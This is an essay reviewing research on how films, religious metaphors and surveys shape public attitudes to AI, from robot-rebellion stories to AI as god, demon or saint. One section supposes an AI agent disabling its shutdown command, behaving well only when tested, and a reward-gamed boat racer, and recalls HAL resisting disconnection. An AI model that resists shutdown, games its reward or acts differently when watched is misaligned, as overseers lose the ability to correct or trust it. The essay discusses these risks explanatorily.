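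None of this can establish what the films cause, because people choose what to watch. A love of gadgets may lead someone to watch *Star Trek*, read technology news and support AI. Brewer and colleagues accounted for each person's starting opinion, which helps to rule out that earlier views of AI explain both what people watched and what they later thought. It can't rule out that fans and non-fans differed in some other way that affected how their opinions changed during the study, which covered the first six months of the COVID-19 pandemic.

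The lack of an overall link is also hard to interpret. The survey treated all science fiction as one category, so the effects of Skynet and of the helpful android Data from *Star Trek* could cancel out. Any wariness people had picked up from films years earlier was already part of their opinion in March 2020.

An experiment can avoid the problem of people choosing their own films by assigning films to them. The psychologist Markus Appel and his co-authors showed some people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role, and others a different film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots afterwards. The researchers argue that science fiction gives meaning to technologies that people would otherwise find disconcerting, so a robot film may sometimes make people less uneasy.

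### Is it independence or feeling that frightens people?

When a machine awakens in a film, it usually gains feelings and a will of its own at the same time. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) studied the two separately in four experiments with 2,702 American adults. Participants read about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and summarises information.

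The autonomous Corion can turn itself on at any time and acts independently of others. In one example, it switches itself on when a breeze cools the room and decides to read about wind and heat instead of doing its calculations. The version without autonomy stays off until somebody turns it on. The sentient Corion has moods and feels "intense pleasure" at the same breeze, while the version without sentience feels nothing.

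Everyone then read about Corion's day at work, which went well until the boss blamed Corion for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped working. The experiments therefore included mild subjection but no revolt. Afterwards, participants rated how harmful AIs in general might be and how well people should treat them, and said whether they supported bans on advanced AI.

The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The third and fourth varied both, so some people read about an assistant with feelings but no independence, or the reverse. The table gives effect sizes as d, which for the last two experiments are approximate conversions from the published test statistics.

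| Experiment | What the text gave Corion | Threat from AI | Moral concern for AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (254 people) | Autonomy | 0.28 | 0.44 | No clear effect |
| 2 (256 people) | Sentience | 0.32 | 0.24 (not quite significant) | 0.30 |
| 3 (741 people) | Autonomy | 0.24 | 0.22 | No clear effect |
| 3 | Sentience | No clear effect | 0.41 | −0.15 |
| 4 (1,451 people) | Autonomy | 0.11 | 0.24 | No clear effect |
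| 4 | Sentience | No clear effect | 0.28 | No clear effect |

Autonomy made AI seem more threatening in every experiment, though the effect was small in the largest one. Sentience did so only in the second experiment, where the text didn't specify whether Corion was autonomous. Participants there seem to have inferred autonomy from sentience, since those who read about a sentient Corion also thought it much more autonomous (d = 1.64). When the text did specify whether Corion was autonomous, sentience didn't make AI seem more threatening. If this is right, the awakening scene in a film is frightening mainly because audiences assume that a machine with feelings will also act autonomously.

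Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience raises moral concern more than autonomy does. The third experiment clearly supports this, but in the fourth the two effects were nearly the same size. Describing AI as sentient or as autonomous made people more inclined to treat it well. A story about an independent machine can therefore make people both more afraid of AI and more sympathetic to it.

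The autonomy text made people see AI as more threatening but did not change their support for bans. In all four experiments, people who saw AI as more threatening were also more likely to support bans (r between 0.45 and 0.58). That correlation could mislead a campaigner into expecting that frightening people would win their support.

### Dangerous aims without a rebel

The fear that machines will act independently is closer to what safety researchers worry about than the fear that they will have feelings. A misaligned system, one with the wrong aims, can be dangerous even if it isn't conscious and doesn't resent people.

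Suppose a company trains an AI agent to keep a website running and scores it by the minutes the site stays up. Engineers sometimes shut the system down for maintenance, which lowers the score. The agent might learn to disable the shutdown command, much as Russell's coffee-fetching robot has a reason to avoid being switched off. Nobody has mistreated it and it has no wish to be free. It may have had the wrong aim since training, rather than changing at a particular moment.

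The difference affects which warning signs people look for. Someone expecting a rebellion would watch for anger, complaints or talk of freedom. In the website example, the agent could be polite throughout, and the clue would be an altered line in a settings file. A chatbot that writes a bitter poem about its servitude may only be imitating stories in its training data. A system could also behave well during tests and badly afterwards, which would look like a sudden awakening but would only require the system to be able to tell when it was being tested.

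The remedies also differ. If resentment were the cause, people might prevent a revolt by treating machines more kindly or by never building ones that can feel. Neither would fix the website agent, whose developers would need to change what they reward, check what the system has learned, and make sure they can still turn it off.

Cave and colleagues worry that people who picture AI as a robot will think about armed machines and overlook real problems such as biased algorithms. The rebellion story may also make a serious risk easier to dismiss, because someone who thinks of *The Terminator* when a researcher warns about losing control of AI may take the warning for science fiction.

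Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, describe a further harm. They interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, none of them studying science or technology, in two rounds between 2021 and 2025. Asked to imagine a very bad future with AI, many thought first of *The Terminator*. About a third used a film as shorthand at some point, and one simply answered "Like the Matrix!". Their descriptions of good futures were brief and abstract, mentioning better healthcare or more security. Vicsek and Pinter argue that people who can't picture a good future in any detail will find it harder to work towards one.

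The same interviews support the story's defenders. The students mostly didn't treat the films as forecasts. They thought milder versions of the problems could be real, which is a sensible way to use fiction. Most of them didn't even like science fiction, so the films have given a wide audience a way to discuss a danger that nobody has experienced in full. The Conversation's *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* draws a similar lesson from *The Terminator*. The story also gets some important things right, including that people can build something they can't control and that a machine might resist being switched off.

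We think the defenders are right that people need some picture of the danger, and the critics are right that resentment explains it poorly. Some of the films offer a better explanation. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the spaceship's computer, HAL, kills most of the crew after learning that two of them plan to disconnect it. The sequel explains that HAL had been built to process information openly and accurately, and was then ordered to hide the mission's true purpose from the crew. The danger came from the people in charge giving HAL conflicting instructions without anyone checking how it would respond, not from a desire to be free.

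## What happens when AI is described as a god, a demon or the end of the world?

A demon is dangerous from the start, unlike HAL and Skynet, which begin as tools and later turn on people. In October 2014, Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". He compared AI developers to the man in horror stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. In the same talk, he suggested that governments might need to oversee the technology.

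In one respect, a demon is a better metaphor for misalignment than a rebel, because a demon was never loyal. But developers shape what their systems aim at, though imperfectly, while a summoner can't change a demon's character. People who take the metaphor seriously may conclude that the only safe course is never to build AI, because stories about demons have no obvious counterpart to testing, monitoring or retraining a system.

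The god metaphor can also mislead people into trusting an AI system just because it is capable. In *Blessed by the algorithm*, the anthropologist Singler (2020) discusses the scholar Randall Reed's claim that people attribute three of God's traits to superintelligent AI: unlimited power, unlimited knowledge and presence everywhere. Reed also asks about perfect goodness. Christians, Jews and Muslims usually take God's power and goodness to go together, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in his "orthogonality thesis" that a system could be far more capable than any human and have almost any aim, good or bad.

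### Promotion, warning and dismissal

*AI apocalypse?* (Fauria, 2025), written for the Associated Press, collects religious language from technology leaders and their critics. The table sorts some of these statements, along with Musk's, by what the speaker seems to be doing.

| Speaker | Words | Apparent use |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2014 | "summoning the demon" | Warning |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, 2023 | "magic intelligence in the sky" | Promotion |
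| Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta, 2024 | People talk "as if they think they're creating God" | Dismissal |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer, 2025 | "It really is godlike" | Warning |
| Dylan Baker, research engineer and critic of the industry, 2025 | Compares "fantastical thinking" about AI with the appeal of cults | Dismissal |
| Max Tegmark, MIT physicist, 2025 | "pseudoreligious pursuit to try to build an alternative God" | Warning, and criticism of AI companies |

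Altman and Zuckerberg both had something to sell. Altman was describing what he called his company's one real product, and Zuckerberg made his remark on a podcast while promoting Meta's own AI.

When a company warns that its technology is dangerously powerful, it also advertises that power, so warning and promotion are hard to separate. Tegmark calls the heads of the four big American AI companies "modern-day prophets" who all preach that AI is so dangerous that they, and nobody else, must build it. Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology at Knox College, told Fauria that Altman has a financial incentive to say that human-level AI is close. But money can't explain all of this language. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted since the 1990s that people will merge with machines, and Geraci says the idea made little money 20 years ago. Hinton began warning the public after leaving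 Google.

Some of Fauria's examples are religious only by a very broad definition. In one, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagines most diseases being defeated and billions of people escaping poverty. This is a huge promise, but it wouldn't require a miracle, since medicine and economic growth have already achieved part of it.

A single book can prompt more than one of these uses. Robert Wright's *The God Test* presents AI as both a singular opportunity and an epochal threat. *Adopt AI or Die?*, an August 2026 review in The New Republic, appeared under the heading "Divine Delusion".

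Two people can both connect AI with the Antichrist and want opposite policies. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who gains power before the end of the world. Fauria reports that the investor Peter Thiel has argued AI could help bring him about, which could be read as a reason to restrain AI. But in an interview with *The New York Times* in June 2025, Thiel said the Antichrist could take over by talking constantly about existential risk and the need for regulation. He therefore fears, at least in part, the people who warn about AI and the world government they might create.

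### Geraci's account of apocalyptic AI

In his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci argues that popular predictions about AI repeat a pattern from ancient Jewish and Christian writing. In that pattern, an upheaval ends the corrupt present world, a perfected world follows, and believers receive glorious new bodies so that they can live there.

Kurzweil's forecast fits this pattern closely. He thinks that by 2045 people will have merged with AI and multiplied their intelligence a millionfold. When Fauria asked whether he considered AI his religion, he eventually said yes.

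The first two columns below follow Geraci's pattern. The third extends it to warnings that AI could cause human extinction, which fit less well.

| Part of the story | Ancient apocalypse | Kurzweil's future | Extinction warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt present | Evil rules and the faithful suffer | Bodies age and brains are limited | Companies race to build systems they may not control |
| Upheaval | God intervenes | AI surpasses and merges with human minds | AI surpasses humans and escapes control |
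| Perfected world | The faithful live on in new bodies | Enhanced people live on | None |

Leaving out the last step changes the story's purpose. Domenico Agostini, who studies ancient apocalyptic literature, told Fauria that in the ancient world "apocalyptic is not negative". The Greek word means "revelation", and these texts encouraged people who were suffering. A warning about extinction offers no such comfort and is usually meant to get somebody to act.

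It also matters whether anyone can stop the upheaval. In Geraci's reading, Kurzweil and similar thinkers replace God with cosmic laws that supposedly guarantee the outcome, which would leave governments little to decide. Hinton says he wants the public to put pressure on politicians, which would be pointless if catastrophe were certain. The closer biblical comparison for him is Jonah, who warned Nineveh that it would fall, but the people changed their ways and the city survived.

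Geraci and Singler give different explanations for why people who reject religion describe AI in religious terms. Geraci thinks humans are inherently religious, so people in Silicon Valley who have abandoned ordinary religion may look for transcendence in AI. In the podcast interview *Artificial Intelligence and Religion*, Singler (2020) says that even aggressive atheists draw on the culture around them when they imagine a superhuman mind, and in the West that culture mostly supplies a single god and an end of the world. She also objects to the idea that AI fills an empty "god-space", because it assumes people are religious only out of need and neglects culture, beauty and the way ideas spread online. Her explanation assumes less than Geraci's, because people can borrow religious words without any religious longing.

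### Religious language on social media

Singler studied how ordinary users apply religious language to algorithms by looking at the phrase "blessed by the algorithm". She found 181 tweets that used it between September 2014 and October 2019 and sorted them by hand into seven types.

Most of the tweets were about everyday luck. In 33, the blessing concerned gig work, such as a good day of driving for the ride-hailing company Lyft. Another 31 were about how well someone's videos or posts had done, and 19 were about good recommendations, for instance from Spotify. The largest group, 54 tweets, used the phrase in a general way, though more than half of these were replies to tweets about somebody's content or recommendations. Another 15 had specific religious elements such as altars or prayer, 7 were negative, and 3 referred to science fiction. The remaining 19 combined two types.

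Including mixed cases, 26 of the 181 tweets (14%) had specific religious elements beyond the phrase itself. Many of these were jokes. One user wished people a blessing and called computer monitors "the new altars".

The phrase does have a serious side. A Lyft driver doesn't know why the app sends a passenger to one car and not another, but the choice affects the driver's income. People have long described forces like that as gods. Some users wrote of "algorithm gods" in the plural, which Singler links to the many platforms they deal with. These gods are unpredictable but mostly kind, and only seven tweets from the same period used "cursed by the algorithm".

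Singler says that the phrase was uncommon and that she isn't trying to prove it was spreading. Her material shows that religious language about AI can be light-hearted and can refer to ordinary software, but it can't show that the language changed anyone's beliefs. She argues that jokes and metaphors can help new religious movements gain legitimacy, and describes one, the Turing Church, whose members hope that technology will one day create gods and resurrect the dead.

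In *Prompts and Prayers*, Chereș, Groza and colleagues (2026) looked for religious language about AI on Reddit. They call the treatment of chatbots as divine or semi-divine "GPTheology". They searched six forums, including ones about Christianity, philosophy and the future, for phrases such as "AI god", "AI saviour" and "pray to AI", and found 2,051 posts and comments. They used a language model to pull out 7,857 statements with a religious or spiritual meaning, and software to merge similar ones into 29 groups of narratives.

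The researchers found people hoping to upload their minds and escape death, people consulting ChatGPT like an oracle, and Christians wondering whether implants that connect brains to AI might produce the Antichrist. One user was polite to chatbots so that "when the AI revolution comes, it will spare me".

These quotations are good evidence that such talk exists, but the study can't show how common it is, because Chereș and colleagues chose many of the discussions for containing religious language. That also weakens their suggestion that the language arose organically. Other search phrases, such as "daily prompts" and "I ask AI for life advice", had nothing to do with religion, yet the language model extracted nearly four religious or spiritual statements per text on average. It may have found religion in posts that had little, and the researchers report no check of its accuracy. They also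 treat prompts as prayers and prompt-writing as ritual, a definition so broad that it would cover typing a question into a search engine.

### Does sounding like a religion make a warning false?

Critics often turn the religious comparison against people who worry about AI. In the *Washington Post* opinion piece *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, Shullenberger (2026) likens the competing AI companies to feuding sects and calls the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky a "prophet". Yudkowsky has argued for years that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Shullenberger points out that Yudkowsky never attended college and has no formal technical training, and that as a teenager he called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life".

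In *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith*, published in a Catholic magazine, Sammons (2026) makes a similar charge, calling TESCREAL a new religion and "an ape of Catholicism". The phrase recalls an old Christian description of the devil as God's ape. "TESCREAL" is a critics' acronym for a group of movements popular among people in AI, including transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings through technology, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future.

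Such comparisons have a reasonable argument behind them. People have predicted the end of the world many times, and it hasn't come. Someone who knew only that a close-knit group expected AI to end the world would be right to be sceptical.

An argument about AI that resembles a religious story can still be correct. Fire falling from the sky and destroying cities is a biblical image, and it also describes what nuclear missiles would do. Studying the Book of Revelation would not show whether the missiles were dangerous. For AI, the relevant questions are whether training can give a system the wrong aims, whether such a system could resist correction, and whether its developers would notice in time. The first problem has already been observed on a small scale, in a boat-racing program that went round in circles collecting points.

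Resemblance to a religious story also doesn't help readers choose between predictions about AI. Kurzweil's predicted paradise resembles one even more than Yudkowsky's predicted catastrophe does, so anyone who rejects the catastrophe for that reason should reject the paradise too. Yudkowsky's lack of a degree isn't decisive either, since Hinton, who has a Nobel Prize, also warns that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

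Reed accepts that culture explains why people describe AI as godlike, but adds that a superintelligent AI might really have godlike power and so be dangerous. Singler replies that he underestimates how far such scenarios come from apocalyptic cultures and science fiction. She may well be right about their origins. That is a reason to examine the scenarios carefully, particularly any details that seem to come from films, but it doesn't show whether a superintelligent AI would be dangerous.

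Some people accused of worshipping AI have objected for decades to comparing AI to a god. Yudkowsky's early writing included the idea of a "Sysop", an AI that would run the world like a computer system. In a 2002 guide that Singler quotes, Mitchell Howe denied that a Sysop would be a god, writing that it would want no worship and "would serve and take orders from mortals".

The cult charge is more useful as a criticism of how people form their beliefs. Someone whose sense of purpose depends on AI changing everything may be too quick to accept evidence that it will, and a group that punishes doubt will miss its own mistakes. Both problems can affect optimists as easily as pessimists. Tegmark makes a better religious comparison when he says the scientific case for merging with machines is no stronger than the case for a religious afterlife. He is comparing evidence, so anyone who disagrees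 can answer with evidence.

### What churches and religious writers say

Some clergy present AI as a character in the end times. In *AI Has a God Problem*, an October *Wall Street Journal* report, Higgins (2026) describes a sermon by Joseph Hutchinson, a 74-year-old Baptist pastor in Orangeburg, South Carolina. Hutchinson pointed his congregation of about 150 people to the Book of Revelation, then warned them that "AI wants to be God." He chose the subject because they kept asking about it, and he said their anxiety about AI exceeded anything he had heard in roughly 50 years of preaching. Higgins thinks churches could become a political problem for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because churches give people a way to organise.

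Hutchinson's sermon attributes an ambition to AI, but many other religious writers attribute that ambition to people. *Antiqua et nova*, a Vatican document on AI issued in January 2025, warns that replacing God with something people have made is idolatry. It says AI may be more seductive than older idols because it can speak, or seem to. It also says that people who worshipped AI would really be worshipping humanity, and would become slaves to their own work.

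The Indian theologian Vinay Samuel also thinks the danger comes from people. According to Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*, he says AI cannot become conscious as humans are, and that it has revived an ancient human urge "to play God". In 2018 the theologian Noreen Herzfeld, whom Singler quotes, used the example of the enchanted broom in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, which "had no intention of causing trouble". In her view, the trouble comes from beginners who dream of power and glory.

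N. T. Wright, a New Testament scholar and former bishop of Durham, took a similar position on a podcast that The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (2026) covered in December. A listener in Washington had compared AI to the Tower of Babel and asked whether superintelligence threatened humanity. Wright's co-host asked whether the Antichrist could be an algorithm. Wright called the identity of the Antichrist "a very American question" that few people in Britain discuss. He was more concerned that people would hand over a God-given responsibility to machines. He asked Christians to pray for wise leaders and wise use of technology, and recalled that fears of nuclear war in the 1950s had eased after the world powers agreed to avoid one.

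Describing AI as an idol has different implications from describing it as a demon or a rebel. In the Book of Exodus, the Israelites make and worship a golden calf. They are responsible, not the calf, and the remedy is for them to stop. This fits chatbot users who trust everything a system tells them, and companies that encourage them to. It fits misalignment less well because a golden calf can't act, while an AI agent can move money or change a settings file. A person who thinks of AI only as an idol may overlook what it could do by itself.

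Pope Leo XIV has asked for political action as well as restraint by believers. He published his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, on 25 May 2026 as *Magnifica humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"). According to RNS's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026), he warns that AI could widen inequality and weaken democracy. He also calls on the world to "disarm AI" by freeing it from military and economic interests, regulating AI companies more strictly, and letting ordinary people help decide how the technology develops. He is using the familiar metaphor of an arms race, with AI as the weapon.

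Religious publications don't always use religious metaphors for AI. *What are the odds you should worry about AI?* (Monte, 2026), a September column in a Baptist outlet, discusses Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned after three years of research at two leading AI companies. It reports that a researcher inside one of the companies put the odds of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 1 in 10. Readers could judge that estimate whatever they believe about the Book of Revelation.

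### Do religious descriptions change what people think?

No published randomized experiment appears to have tested whether reading about AI as a god or a demon changes how dangerous people think it is. The closest evidence is the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, in which a warning about the end of humanity made little difference to support for AI.

If the effect of "demon" were as small as the average for political metaphors, about a tenth of a standard deviation, researchers would need around 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They would also have to account for participants who believe in demons. A reader who thinks Satan may be speaking through ChatGPT would take "AI is a demon" as a literal claim, so we may learn little about that reader from research on metaphors.

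*Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (2023) includes an experiment in which 1,400 people read about three recent advances, either in AI or in other areas of science. Those who read about AI reported weaker religious conviction afterwards. The researchers suspected that people see AI, like God, as operating outside the laws of nature. They considered presenting AI as godlike in the experiment but decided against it, because the suggestion might itself have affected participants' answers about religion.

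In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) prompted people to think about God and then asked whether they would take recommendations from AI or from humans. Across eight experiments with 2,462 participants, those thinking about God were more willing to consider the AI's recommendations. The choices included food, mutual funds, dental procedures and romantic partners, according to *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business.

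Karataş and Cutright proposed that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes, so they rely less on human advice. They also tested whether God and AI seem alike because both are mysterious, and found no support for this. So even if its findings are correct, the study doesn't show that people trust AI because they see it as a god.

The main result has not replicated well. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) closely repeated the five experiments originally run online. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in an atlas of replications, classes the attempt as failed. The effects were not statistically different from zero, and four of the five correlations were 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00.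 A correlation of 0.03 is equivalent to a d of about 0.06.

Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, suggest two reasons for the difference: how well participants followed the instructions, and what they already thought of AI. Either is possible, particularly since opinions of AI were changing quickly at the time. Moore and colleagues didn't repeat the other three experiments, so those results could still be sound. The original paper also has data on 53,563 people in 21 countries and their use of automated financial advisers, but these data can't show that thinking about God causes anything. For now, the effect is too uncertain to rely on.

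Surveys also give little reason to assume that religious people will avoid AI. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September. People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. A correlation of that size accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked.

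Most of the link seems to come from religious participants' general habit of seeking moral advice more often from many sources, even when religious ones are excluded. When the researchers accounted for this habit and for people's views of AI and of morality, the direct link disappeared in the first survey and shrank by more than two thirds in the second. A tendency to see chatbots as human-like made no clear separate difference. The surveys measured advice-seeking rather than fear, so the same person could consult a chatbot and also worry about the Antichrist. In the American metaphor survey, too, people who called AI a god trusted it more than others did.

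Hutchinson suggests that talk about AI may also affect religious belief. He told Higgins that when people hear others predicting doom, they conclude that "the preacher must have been right". Alarming talk about AI seems to make Revelation more believable in his church. In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, reading about advances in AI weakened religious conviction. The two are compatible, since the participants read about what AI can achieve, while Hutchinson's congregation is worried about the destruction it might cause.

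## What follows from describing AI as a saint or moral guide?

A chatbot that people ask for moral advice has a role closer to a saint's than to a demon's. "Saint" commonly means either a patron who watches over people and helps when they ask, or someone so good that they never do wrong. The two meanings create different expectations of AI.

### The patron and the pure agent

In a 2025 essay for the Social Science Research Council, a professor of religion at Appalachian State University proposes the patron saint as a metaphor for AI. Saints were once human and became something more. Developers build chatbots from a huge amount of human writing, so chatbots also come from humanity and have more knowledge than any one person. Neither saints nor chatbots have bodies, and both are available at any hour.

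The essay draws on two scholars of Christianity. Peter Brown found that early Christians thought of saints as "invisible friends" who cared for a person from birth until after death. He connected this with Roman patronage, in which powerful people protected those below them. Robert Orsi studied American Catholic women's devotion to St Jude, which spread in the 1930s. One woman credited the saint with getting her a prom date and, decades later, with finding her a neighbourhood to retire to. The essay compares these relationships with the "digital companions" that Mustafa Suleyman predicted in 2024, when he described AI as a "new digital species". That description is much warmer than the one in his 2026 warning, which called AI engines "internally hollow".

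People who think of AI as a patron saint will expect help always to be available, but they needn't expect it to be perfect. In some Catholic folk traditions, for example, people turn a statue of St Anthony upside down until he grants their request. The metaphor's main weakness is that it hides the company behind the chatbot. AI companies want subscriptions, much as Roman patrons expected loyalty in return for their help, but a saint has no commercial interest in the people who pray to him.

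Calling an AI system a saint is riskier for AI safety when it means that the system never does wrong. Such a system would need no supervision, and even its refusals would look like acts of conscience. The essay doesn't go this far, and its author accepts that chatbots may lack the saints' "sheen of holiness".

The example of actual saints is a poor reason to trust anyone without checks. The Catholic Church declares people saints only after their deaths and an investigation of their lives, and for centuries an official called the devil's advocate argued against each candidate. Developers, by contrast, release AI systems while still learning how those systems behave, then replace them with new versions.

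We found no experiment that measures what people believe after AI is described to them as a saint, in either sense. The American metaphor survey had no group for saints. A good way to test this would be to describe the same chatbot to some people as an ever-present patron and to others as incapable of wrongdoing, then ask both groups how often somebody should check its work. For now, the evidence covers a related question, how much moral authority people give AI.

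### Who gives better moral advice?

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test, now mainly of historical interest, in which 286 American adults read ten pairs of short passages. Each pair explained why some act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair and a university student the other. The researchers had picked the best student answers from a class of 68.

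Participants didn't know a computer had written anything, and only seven guessed. For each pair, they chose which writer seemed more intelligent, more virtuous and so on, or said they had no preference. GPT-4 won more pairs than the students on most qualities. On average, it won about three more of the ten pairs on intelligence but only about one more on virtue, and the two were level on compassion.

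Nearly everyone who gave these ratings thought they were judging a human writer, so the ratings don't show that people think AI is virtuous. When the same participants were later asked how willing they would be to seek moral advice from AI, their answers averaged 2.4 on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely").

GPT-4's writing style may also have helped it. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply, makes this argument about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Some of the original data fit that argument. GPT-4's passages were about 25% longer than the students', and once participants knew that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 70% said the two differed in word choice and length.

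In a 2025 paper, first released as a preprint, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a stronger human adviser, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes *The Ethicist*, an advice column in *The New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the column without knowing that some of it came from AI. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. In a first study, with 501 people, an older model's explanations were rated slightly higher than those by ordinary Americans.

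In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls it "wrongheaded" to treat the average judgement of casual online raters as more reliable than Appiah's. He argues that people who rate advice quickly may not appreciate an answer Appiah has thought about for a long time. We agree that popularity is a poor measure of moral truth. It is also hard to infer good character from these ratings, because developers train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers. Even a system with the wrong aims could produce answers that raters like.

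Both headlines make this inference easier. The Decoder's refers to "human experts", but the only expert was one columnist, and the study measured raters' opinions. Scientific American's uses the cautious word "seem" but still describes the chatbots as ethical. The studies rated only the chatbots' advice, and someone who gives excellent advice about honesty may still be dishonest.

### What changes when people know it is AI

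Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, studied how people respond to ethical advice when they know its source. Their pilot study used dilemmas published in Appiah's column after GPT-4's release. Together, online participants, business students, and a small panel of academics and clergy found GPT-4's advice about as useful as Appiah's. GPT-4 had one of his replies as a style example, so the comparison depended less on who wrote more smoothly.

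In the main experiment, the researchers randomly divided 642 people into three groups. The first group read only the dilemmas and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose AI 27.4% of the time. The second group read advice from both, correctly labelled, and chose the AI's as more useful 46.8% of the time. The third group read the same advice without labels and chose the AI's 53.7% of the time.

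The gap of about seven points between the last two groups is the most reliable result, because only the labels differed. The jump from 27% to 47% is harder to interpret because, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge, the question also changed, from whose advice people would like to which advice was more useful. Someone might find a chatbot's answer useful and still want to talk to a human.

In this experiment, the label "AI" made moral advice less attractive. If people generally thought of AI as a saint, the label should have made the advice more attractive. Similarly, participants in *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) agreed less with justifications they believed AI had written, whoever had actually written them. That result is less clear, because participants may have disliked a justification first and then guessed that it came from a machine.

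In a study in China, Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao tested whether people think a chatbot has moral feelings, which one would expect a saint to have (Dolan, 2026, *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*). They had 447 people, mostly young, urban and well educated, chat about stress for about six minutes with a bot that was either warm and used emojis or formal and efficient. Each person then read a moral dilemma, with lives at stake in some versions and lesser harm in others. The bot recommended either harming one person to help more people or refusing to harm anyone.

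When the stakes were low, people tended to trust the warm bot more than the formal one and think it more capable of caring. In life-or-death cases, they attributed more moral emotion, meaning concern or sympathy for others, to the formal bot, especially if it recommended sacrificing one person to save several. Zhang suggests that participants saw this recommendation as a sign of concern for as many lives as possible.

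If these results hold elsewhere, a friendly manner suits a chatbot that helps with everyday troubles, as a patron saint might, but people want it to act more like a careful judge when lives are at stake. This is our extrapolation, because the study tested tone and recommendations and never called the bot a saint. Zhang also stresses that the study measured people's perceptions and doesn't show that chatbots have moral emotions.

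### Spiritual advice from a chatbot

Two large American surveys seem to disagree about whether people want AI's help with religion. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) found that 48% of practising Christians would "completely or somewhat" trust AI to help them grow spiritually. The Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) found that 73% of Americans want AI to play "no role at all" in advising people about their faith in God, and only about 11% want it to play even a small role.

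| | Barna | Kennedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,514 US adults, with separate figures for practising Christians | 5,023 US adults |
| Recruitment | Online, with quotas to match the population | Random sample of home addresses |
| Date | November 2025 | June 2025 |
| Question | How far would you trust AI's advice on growing spiritually? | What role should AI play in advising people about their faith in God? |

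The wording probably explains much of the gap between the Barna and Pew results. Barna asked people about themselves, and "growing spiritually" could include something as modest as a plan for reading the Bible. Gloo's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority in Americans' Lives* reports that about four in ten practising Christians say AI has helped them with prayer, Bible study or spiritual growth. Pew asked what AI should do in society, and "advising people about their faith in God" sounds like a more serious role. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a psalm might still not want AI advising others on whether to believe.

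In the Pew survey, people's openness to AI depended on the task. While 73% wanted AI kept out of advice about faith, 73% said in answer to another question that they would let it help them at least a little with everyday tasks.

The samples also differ. In Barna's results, practising Christians trusted AI more than non-practising Christians in nearly every area of life. Zheng and colleagues also found that people who prayed and attended services more often were more likely to agree that chatbots are trusted authorities on morality, and this belief accounted for roughly a fifth of the link between religious practice and asking AI for moral advice. People who answer online surveys may also be more comfortable with technology than those Pew recruits by post.

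Barna asked all adults another question, so the result can be compared with the 11%, which also covers all adults. In response, 30% agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's. This is still much higher than 11%, but the 30% may not all see AI as a spiritual authority, because someone who trusts neither pastors nor chatbots could also sincerely agree.

In the same Barna survey, 65% of practising Christians were also concerned about AI starting to act as a replacement for God, 72% about it replacing pastors or other spiritual leaders, and 83% about it misinterpreting scripture. Barna says the Christians most open to AI are often the most unsettled by it, but the headline percentages don't prove this. If 48% would trust AI with their spiritual growth and 65% fear that it will replace God, the share who do both could be anywhere from 13% to 48%. *Christians View AI as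 a Gift—and a Threat*, Barna's first report from the survey, found that 19% of practising Christians scored high on both opportunity and risk, compared with 7% of Americans with no faith.

A person can trust AI and still fear that it will replace God. Christians who pray to saints have long had to distinguish asking a saint for help from worshipping one, and many Protestants reject the practice because they think it blurs that line. Someone who finds a chatbot useful for Bible study may have the same worry about asking it for help. The patron metaphor fits such people fairly well, since they want help but are wary of giving the helper too much authority.

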